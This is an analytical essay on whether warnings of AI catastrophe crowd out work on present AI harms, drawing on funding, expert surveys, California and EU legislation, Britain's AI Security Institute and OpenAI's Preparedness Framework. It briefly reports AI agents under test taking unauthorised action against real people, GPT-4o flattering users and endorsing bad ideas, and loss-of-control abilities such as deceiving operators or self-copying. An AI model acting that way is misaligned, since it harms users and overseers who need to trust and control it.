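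Coefficient Giving is recruiting, so it has a reason to stress how badly it needs people. But its behaviour supports the claim. It approved $10m for a new institute 12 days after first discussing the idea, and it encourages the organisations it funds to ask for larger budgets and pay higher salaries. *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly says that billionaires have "most of the obvious things covered". The post makes an exception for political candidates and partisan groups, which can't accept some kinds of institutional money.

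Money still matters for safety work. Coefficient Giving expects to reject many good proposals, and safety laboratories need expensive computing power as well as staff. Work on present harms may be short of both money and people. A typical Humanity AI grant is $500,000, while Coefficient Giving offers new safety organisations up to $20m to build at scale.

How much safety organisations' hiring damages work on present harms depends on where they recruit. Coefficient Giving is trying to attract employees of AI companies. The new institute, led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and up to 100 by September 2027. Few of these people would otherwise have worked on bias or fraud, so hiring them takes little from that work. American health departments had no such outside supply of nurses when they needed staff for smallpox clinics in 2003.

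People who can already do both jobs are the most likely to move. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,328 authors with at least two papers who had used terms from both fields, which is more than the number who had used terms from only one. Some had used just a word or two from the other list, but others could probably take a safety job without retraining. Nobody appears to have counted how many have done so since safety budgets began to grow. Humanity AI's open call depends less on such specialists, because it is for projects led by workers, artists, students and teachers. A research institute such as DAIR is at more risk of losing them, since it may have to compete for them with a safety laboratory that can pay more.

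## What AI laws cover, compared with where experts expect harm

Legislators, like researchers, can work on only so many problems at once. If warnings of catastrophe had crowded out their work on present harms, AI bills and laws would deal mainly with weapons and loss of control, and seldom with privacy or discrimination. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped produce two datasets that allow a rough check. One sorts about 1,000 governance documents by the risks they cover, and the other records how dangerous 272 experts think those risks are.

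### How a language model sorted the documents

In a pilot study, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 950 documents using MIT's list of 24 kinds of AI risk, which runs from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar texts maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

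*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* used a language model to rate how well each document covered each risk, because there were so many texts to read. According to CSET, the researchers chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. For an April 2026 update, they replaced the five-point rating with three grades (no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage) and rewrote the instructions to make the model less overconfident, according to a summary by learnbydoingwithsteven.

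In the updated results from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, these risks had the most coverage:

- security weaknesses in AI systems
- governance failure
- AI that lacks capability or robustness
- loss of privacy
- lack of transparency

These had the least:

- the welfare and rights of AI systems
- risks from many AI agents interacting
- the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort
- power centralisation
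- environmental harm

Two of the most covered risks are easy to misread. "Security weaknesses" means flaws that let someone attack an AI system. Using AI to attack other people falls under a separate category, weapons and cyberattacks, so the high rank of security weaknesses is not evidence that lawmakers are preoccupied with catastrophe. "Governance failure" means regulation that can't keep up with AI, which almost any bill to regulate AI touches on. The researchers found that the model tended to overrate documents that contained governance language, which may have inflated this category's coverage.

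The broad pattern in the ratings deserves more trust than the exact order. Most of the documents are American, mainly from the federal government, and many are only proposals. A bill that died in committee counts as much as a law in force. The ratings also leave out fines, inspectors and budgets, so a law with no means of enforcement can score as well as one with heavy penalties. Six documents are a small basis for choosing a model, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* (2026) reports that a systematic validation study is still under way.

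### How the experts rated the same risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

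For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a scenario with "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards. The scale defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
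|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1m | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1m–$100m | Breach affecting up to 1m people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1m deaths | $100m–$10bn | Breach affecting over 1m people, up to society-wide loss of privacy |
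| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1m deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100bn or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, explains that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it at the highest level that applied. A risk could therefore be rated catastrophic because of financial loss alone.

Three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of five: dangerous capabilities (such as skill at deception or weapons design), competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems), and weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. With pragmatic safeguards, five stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

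Similar average severity scores can hide large differences in the chance of catastrophe. On discrimination, one expert gave 70 points to substantial harm and 30 to severe harm, for an average of 3.3 and no chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities scored only slightly higher, although the panel gave them a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. Each step up the scale multiplies the financial loss by a hundred or more, but the average counts every step equally. Average severity is therefore a poor substitute for expected loss, and the chance of catastrophe is more useful for comparing rare disasters.

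### Why the percentages are judgements

The study's percentages are averages of experts' estimates, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, indicates how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts. It does not account for the possibility that most of them are wrong.

The figures may be too high. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, of whom 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered. People worried about AI may have been more willing to take part, and may have been most worried about their own subjects. The researchers also warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for catastrophe by 2030, but they used a much stricter threshold, 800m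 deaths in one case, so their estimates don't show how large any exaggeration is.

The definition of catastrophe matters even more. In pilot tests, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10bn to $100bn because some risks already cause more than $10bn of damage a year. Spread over five years, $100bn is $20bn a year, and one expert on false information argued that worldwide losses were already far above that. On that reading, millions of ordinary frauds can add up to a catastrophe without any single disaster. This differs from Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which small harms weaken society until it collapses, because here the losses are simply added together.

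It is also unclear how much harm the experts blamed on AI. In a comment on Slattery's announcement of the study, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), the reader Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes, not just AI. If they wouldn't, the experts may have blamed AI for disasters that could happen without it. Some of the experts' comments support this suspicion. One expert, explaining the danger of losing a shared sense of reality, cited the costs of the war in Ukraine, trade wars and disagreements over COVID-19. AI was at most a partial cause of these.

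The 18 risks also cannot be combined into a single probability. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities". MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against producing a single total.

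The study is still useful for comparing risks because the experts rated all of them on the same scale. It does not show how to divide a budget, since the researchers did not ask what each safeguard would cost or how well it would work.

### Coverage and expected harm side by side

The table compares the two datasets. "Middle" means that a risk was in neither the five most covered nor the five least covered.

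| Risk | Coverage in governance documents | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Middle | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Middle | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Bottom five | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | Middle | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | Top five | About 14% | At least 5% |
| False information | Middle | 12.8% | At least 5% |
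| Inequality and unemployment | Middle | Over 10% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | Bottom five | Over 10% | 12% |
| Loss of privacy | Top five | At least 5% | At least 5% |

The experts think false information, job losses and environmental damage each have at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic. Critics of catastrophe framing want governments to address these same harms. When each expert could name three top concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 22.1% disinformation and influence. It would be difficult to sort these experts into one camp concerned with present harms and another concerned with catastrophe.

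The coverage figures do not fit the distraction argument well. Privacy and transparency, both long-standing concerns of people who work on present harms, are among the most covered risks, while weapons and dangerous capabilities are not. The five least covered risks include the welfare of AI systems and risks from interacting agents, so lawmakers have also neglected some of the more speculative problems.

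The critics' complaint of neglect is strongest for power centralisation, which has low coverage and an 18% chance of catastrophe. DAIR's reply to the pause letter had warned about it in 2023. But attention to extinction may not be the cause of this neglect. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage depends on how mature a topic is in policy debates and how easily it fits existing legal concepts. Governments, for example, had privacy laws and data regulators long before ChatGPT. Laws on monopolies, unemployment benefits or power stations can also apply to AI without mentioning it, and AGORA would leave them out, so the low coverage of power centralisation and the environment probably overstates their neglect.

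TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* (2026) offers a different explanation, that governments act quickly on security but delay action on fairness, labour and concentrated power. Its main example is a Trump administration executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models. The order followed reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. Security threats fit the duties of existing agencies, whereas nobody is clearly responsible for dealing with concentrated power. TechTarget also lists transparency among the delayed subjects, although it is one of the most covered in AI legislation. Both can be true if legislators write many bills about transparency but presidents act fast only on security.

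Companies' own rules focus more on catastrophe than legislation does. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored both. Anthropic's policy on managing dangerous models scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the European Union's AI Act, and 2.3 on security and conflict, compared with 0.5 for the Act. On economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's framework scored zero. These documents set out what a company intends to do about its own models, so they were unlikely to protect workers from unemployment. They would be evidence of crowding out only if companies had dropped other commitments to write them.

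AI governance documents match the experts' expectations more closely on industries than on risks. The experts thought the most vulnerable sectors were information, finance and national security. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists information and national security among the sectors these documents mention most, along with public administration and scientific research. Finance is not on that list, although the experts were concerned about fraud and market manipulation.

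All of this evidence describes a single point in time. A better test of crowding out would compare the number of bills on discrimination or privacy before and after the warnings of spring 2023, and account for other causes such as a change in which party controls Congress. Individual bills provide more direct evidence, because legislators and governors usually give reasons for rejecting them.

### California's 2025 session

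In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk and signed several on deepfakes. In 2025, he signed a bill on catastrophic risk, and two bills on present harms failed.

| Bill | Main provisions | Outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents; protects whistleblowers | Signed 29 September |
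| SB 243 | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind children at least every three hours to take a break | Signed 13 October |
| SB 7 | Employers must tell workers about automated decision systems and may not rely on them alone to discipline or dismiss anyone | Vetoed 13 October |
| AB 1064 | Would have barred companion chatbots for children unless they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm | Vetoed 13 October |

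SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage, in a single incident. On the Delphi scale, 51 deaths would be only "substantial" harm. The law is also fairly light, relying mainly on disclosure and on fines of up to $1m per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. SB 243, which addresses a present harm, gives victims a remedy that SB 53 does not, by letting people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 each time.

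The veto of SB 7 is the best candidate for crowding out, since Newsom rejected its protections for workers two weeks after approving SB 53. However, he signed SB 243 on the same day as the veto, which suggests he had not decided that one major AI law was enough for the year. SB 53 and SB 243 also put duties on technology companies, whereas SB 7 would have applied to employers throughout the economy, so signing SB 53 did little to reduce employers' tolerance for regulation.

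Newsom said SB 7 was too broad because it required notices even for innocuous software and restricted useful tools. He also wanted to see how new state privacy rules on automated decisions worked first. Business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, had made similar objections to the bill's scope and cost. The similarity doesn't prove that lobbying changed his mind, but it makes pressure from employers a better explanation than fear of extinction. The legislature had passed both SB 7 and SB 53 in the same session, so the catastrophe bill did not keep it from passing the workplace bill.

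AB 1064 failed for a similar reason. Newsom thought its broad restrictions might amount to a ban on children using these products, and technology companies had lobbied against it. SB 243, the narrower chatbot bill, became law while families were suing AI companies over young people's suicides. The two bills addressed the same present harm and competed more directly with each other than with SB 53, because signing SB 243 made it easier to reject the stronger AB 1064.

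Both new laws took effect on 1 January 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, introduced another workplace bill, SB 947, that year, so the frontier-model law had not ended legislators' interest in the subject. The larger threat to state laws came from President Trump, who in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold back American companies, an argument that applies to laws on catastrophe as well as laws on discrimination.

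A law like SB 53 can't fill the gap that SB 7's veto left, because an employer can misuse even a perfectly secure system to dismiss people unfairly. The Delphi researchers argue that safeguards on a general-purpose model could reduce several risks at once, since the same model might help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. For risks such as unemployment and concentrated power, they point instead to competition policy and labour protections.

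### The delay to Europe's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of harm. Its rules for "high-risk" uses apply to, among others, systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. The European Commission proposed these rules in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Negotiators later added duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons and loss of control.

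The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with the Commission able to impose fines a year later. The main high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026) lists the proposed dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Talks between member states and the European Parliament failed on 28 April 2026. According to the *AI Governance Handbook*, they provisionally agreed on 7 May to move the high-risk deadline to December 2027.

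Rules aimed partly at catastrophe started on time while rules on discrimination were delayed, which at first looks like crowding out. The delay hurts people whom hiring or credit software treats unfairly, although European data protection and equal treatment laws still apply to them.

The Commission, however, defended the delay on other grounds. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and it wanted to reduce the burden on European business. It had been trying to simplify laws in many fields since early 2025, including rules on companies' environmental reporting. In February 2025 it also announced that it would withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier for victims to claim compensation for damage caused by AI. Competitiveness explains all of these decisions, including the changes outside AI, which catastrophe framing does not explain.

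The two sets of rules may still have competed for officials' time. The Commission's AI Office spent much of 2024 and 2025 organising a code of practice for general-purpose models, which came out in July 2025. The Commission then missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which uses count as high-risk. If the same specialists had to do both jobs, the code could have delayed the guidance. The code is a less likely cause of the late standards, which separate European standards bodies were writing. Records of how the AI Office assigned its staff would help show whether work on the code delayed the guidance.

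In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause of both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the general-purpose duties took effect the following month. By the time the Commission changed its mind about a delay, the high-risk rules were the main part of the Act that had not yet taken effect.

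## The British AI Safety Institute's change of remit

Britain's main response to advanced AI was a research body instead of a law like Europe's AI Act. The government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a remit covering risks from biased software to humans losing control of AI. Fifteen months later, it renamed the institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. The institute published plans and research before and after the change, so readers can check whether its work on present harms shrank.

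### The summit at Bletchley Park

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries attending signed a declaration, quoted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), which said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, meaning mainly general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. Most of the summit's roundtables on risk also emphasised frontier AI.

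Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners protested to Sunak in an open letter. The TUC, which represents British trade unions, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. Cantwell-Corn (2023) published extracts in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks, and that it had marginalised the people most affected by AI while companies helped shape the rules for their own products. They wrote about workers fired by algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

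The letter is good evidence about the summit's agenda and guest list but weaker evidence of crowding out, because it doesn't identify a programme on present harms that the government cancelled or postponed to hold the summit. The signatories also thought the two kinds of work were complementary, arguing that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

### A remit wider than the summit's

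Sunak had announced the institute a few days earlier. According to UKAuthority, he said it would study both the gravest dangers and "social harms", such as biased systems and false information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) turned this into four "evaluation priorities":

- capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons
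- effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining to direct its work on societal impacts.

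The institute's published research was narrower than the plan. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, AI agents and safeguards. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, lists 25 blog posts from before it was renamed, and none has a title or summary about bias. Its clearest move towards work on bias was a call for grant applications. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, says the suggested topics included AI reinforcing social biases in transport or emergency services.

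### The announcement of February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had since replaced Sunak's, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on the most serious risks, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change".

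Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). A spokesperson for his department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the institute". The spokesperson's claim is close to the truth about what the institute had published but wrong about its remit, because the government's own list of evaluation priorities included biased outputs and discrimination.

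The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported two objections. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, said the change could leave unaddressed a range of harms that the government had promised the institute would tackle. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that the largest internet platforms would end up deciding what data is used to train AI.

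Birtwistle was right that the government had dropped a commitment, but that is different from stopping work. Nobody has identified a bias project that the institute shut down, whereas British officials who paused pandemic planning in 2019 had staff and unfinished documents to put aside.

### Work on present harms before and after

In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* set out six areas of risk. One of them, autonomous systems, was about loss of control. Two others were human influence, which covers persuasion and emotional bonds with chatbots, and societal resilience, which was new that year. Meyer had reported when the remit changed that the institute was no longer monitoring societal risks and no longer seemed to be focusing on AI that escapes control, but neither proved true.

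The societal resilience team explained its priorities in the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, published that July: overreliance on AI in critical services, emotional dependence, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The table compares the 2023 plan with the 2025 priorities and the work that followed.

| Subject | Evaluation plan, 2023 | Priorities, 2025 | Later work |
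|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Ruled out | No post listed |
| Privacy | Included | Not mentioned as a priority | Joint tests with other countries, partly on leaks of sensitive information |
| Persuasion and misinformation | Included | Included | Studies of how AI persuades people and whether chatbots misinform voters |
| Emotional reliance | Partly, as "psychological impacts" | Included | Research on AI companions and emotional support |
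| Fraud and child abuse images | Only cybercrime mentioned | Included, with a new team for criminal misuse | A method for testing AI's help with fraud; a plan to prevent abuse images |
| Jobs | Not mentioned | Monitored | Pilot study of AI and productivity at work |

Bias therefore clearly lost its place among the institute's priorities. So did privacy, although ministers didn't announce that. Work on most of the other present harms grew. Judging by titles and summaries, about two of the 25 posts before the renaming dealt with harm to people or society other than hacking, weapons and loss of control, compared with about 11 of the 72 between then and late October 2026.

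This research includes Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, which draws on studies with nearly 100,000 participants. In studies that followed people over time, participants sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

A count of blog posts is a crude measure, because a short announcement counts as much as two years of research. It can also lag behind the institute's decisions. The institute published its main persuasion study in *Science* in December 2025, nearly two years after hiring Summerfield, so some of the work published after the renaming may have been decided on before it. If managers had cut this work in 2025, the effect might only be appearing now. None of the 18 posts listed after 8 June 2026 is mainly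 about a societal harm. But the human influence team's first two posts were a year apart, so a gap of less than five months is weak evidence of a cut. The institute also had an emergency in those months, when AI agents it was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### The institute's budget and grants

The institute's budget was not shrinking when it took on criminal work. The institute grew out of a government taskforce that received £100m in 2023. Mint's *AI oversight* says it got £240m from the government in 2025 and spends about £66m a year, compared with $10m for its American equivalent. In October 2026 the government promised another £120m, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. FEMA, by contrast, lost money and programmes when it moved into a security department after 2001.

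These figures don't show how the institute divides its money between teams, but its grants give a partial idea. In April 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4m in total, for protecting critical infrastructure and social systems. In February 2026 a £27m programme funded 60 projects on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Other organisations contributed some of the £27m, so the institute could not have spent all of it on present harms.

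### What happened to the work on bias elsewhere

Kyle answered the critics by saying that others in government were dealing with bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) mentioned two programmes in his department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination that consider both the software and the people using it. The department's work on AI assurance was meant to ensure organisations adopted AI safely and responsibly.

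If those programmes had grown when the institute stopped working on bias, the change would have divided the work sensibly. The government does not appear to have published figures showing whether either programme gained or lost money. Kyle's department no longer exists. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced its break-up in July 2026. The AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, and online safety and misinformation went to the culture department. The same reorganisation moved the government's equality office to the housing ministry. The announcement does not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus.

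The autumn 2026 Budget also put far more money into security. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the technology trade association techUK counted at least £415m for AI security, including £165m for protection against biological threats. The highlights it lists include £23m for an institute studying AI and the economy but nothing specifically for bias. HM Treasury promised £10m a year to study how AI will reshape jobs in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which may overlap with the £23m. So job losses, a present harm that concerns many members of the public, did attract new money. A small fairness programme could have continued without appearing in a list of highlights, but the government still has not publicly answered Birtwistle's doubt about whether it had a plan.

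### Catastrophe, national security or Washington

Fear of catastrophe is a poor explanation for the 2025 announcement. The institute gained a team to work on fraud and child abuse images, neither of which threatens mass death. The press release did not mention loss of control, the danger most closely associated with extinction warnings, and some people worried about that danger disliked the new emphasis. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, from the Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for AI safety, compared an exclusive focus on misuse to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. In his letter, Kyle did also warn of risks from "the models themselves", so he had not abandoned the subject.

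National security fits the new tasks better. The institute was to work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory and the Home Office, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The choice of director also suggests a security focus. According to the AI Security Institute, Adam Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. But he wrote in December 2025 that he had joined only a few months earlier (Beaumont 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*), so his appointment was more likely a result of the change than a cause.

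Meyer thought the government was falling into line with President Trump, who had just rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. In the week of the renaming, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, though the British government gave its own reasons, including a lack of clarity about global governance. The evidence for Meyer's view is circumstantial. But freedom of speech had not been among the institute's four evaluation priorities, so promising not to focus on it changed nothing in practice, and the promise makes more sense as a message to an American administration hostile to diversity programmes and AI regulation.

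The institute probably published so little on bias in 2024 because it began by testing the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and an employer can discriminate with much simpler software. American politics can't be the reason, since Biden was still president and his own order covered bias. The focus on catastrophe therefore probably mattered more in 2023, when it influenced what kind of institute Britain built, than in 2025. But without the concern about frontier models, the government might not have built an institute at all, and the research on persuasion and emotional reliance might not exist.

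### Whether safety testing hides documented harms

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue that the Bletchley summit and a parallel G7 process created a "visibility gap", in which policymakers' focus on technical safety and speculative catastrophes drew attention away from harms that researchers had already documented. Most of the team worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

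To make those harms more visible, they reviewed 167 academic papers on large general-purpose models, nearly all published between January 2018 and July 2023. They sorted the harms into 14 categories, covering effects on individuals, society and the natural world. Many of the papers were about bias and discrimination.

The review shows that researchers had plenty to say about present harms. It doesn't measure the gap, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not count how often policy documents or ministers mentioned these harms before or after the extinction warnings. Their description fits the summit's agenda well, but it doesn't fit the founding remit of the institute launched there, which included most of the social harms that concerned them.

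A different explanation for the gap is that safety institutes test models, while many harms arise from how people use them. Tech Policy Press's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* points out that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still produce unsafe results where people deploy it. For example, it may work badly in a local language, or the people affected may have no way to challenge a decision. A testing laboratory would miss these problems even if nobody there believed in extinction risk. The British government partly foresaw this in 2023, when it suggested that tests for societal harm also use incident reports and data collected after a model's release.

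*Whose Safety?* (2026) supports this explanation. It examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found that none named Black communities and 37% described no harm at all. The papers were mostly about what a model does, such as producing a forbidden answer, and seldom about who gets hurt. Few dealt with catastrophic harm either, so a focus on catastrophe can't explain why Black communities were left out. Research on harms to Black people in health care, hiring and speech recognition appears mainly in ethics papers, under the heading of bias. A government institute that excludes bias from its remit is likely to overlook that evidence.

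Model testing could still help with present harms. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* criticised the emphasis on frontier risks but welcomed the Bletchley agreement that governments would have a role in testing models before release. AlgorithmWatch thought such tests could help check high-risk systems against standards, so that companies did not simply assess themselves. An institute that already has access to a new model could probably add tests for biased answers at modest cost, although those tests would not reveal how an employer or a bank later used the model.

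## OpenAI's catastrophe framework and harm to distressed users

Government institutes can test a model, but the company that builds it decides what else to test for and what would delay a release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published rules for preventing catastrophes since 2023. It also faces dozens of lawsuits over harm to individual users, some of whom died by suicide. Preventing catastrophes and protecting individual users both draw on the company's staff, computing power and management time, so work on one could crowd out work on the other.

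### What the Preparedness Framework covers

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. According to a footnote, OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and its other safety work covers many lesser harms. The framework therefore in effect reserves some testing and management time for the most severe risks.

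OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- Evaluators can measure the capability.
- The harm would reach the threshold for severity.
- The risk is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

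Three areas met the criteria in 2025. Each has two thresholds.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction |
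| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a skilled engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by achieving a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified them. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, but executives make the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

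The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

### Why persuasion left the tracked list

The first version of the framework also tracked persuasion. The Critical threshold for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that ran against their natural interest. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

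OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains where the company moved the work. The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, would cover some of it. OpenAI would also restrict political campaigning with its products and investigate misuse such as covert influence operations. It was already studying bias and users' emotional well-being outside the framework.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (models adapted with further training). But he was happy overall to see the framework updated, according to Fortune (2025).

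Keeping persuasion on the list would probably not have protected distressed users. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in 2024, and the old rules allowed the release of models with that rating. The company's tests measured whether the model could change people's political opinions, but a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion strengthens a belief the user already holds.

OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its rules but restored it in May 2026 because of new laws aimed mainly at catastrophe. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the European code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", such as election interference, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no detailed thresholds for it. The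 kind of manipulation covered has little to do with a lonely or suicidal user.

### The GPT-4o update and the first lawsuits

Ten days after OpenAI revised the framework, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later acknowledged that it had no pre-release test specifically for this fault, known as sycophancy. Some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but the company released the update because users in trials liked it.

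In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The Daily Aus reports that they allege ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. OpenAI said in a post that month that its safeguards for people in distress could fall short, including in long conversations.

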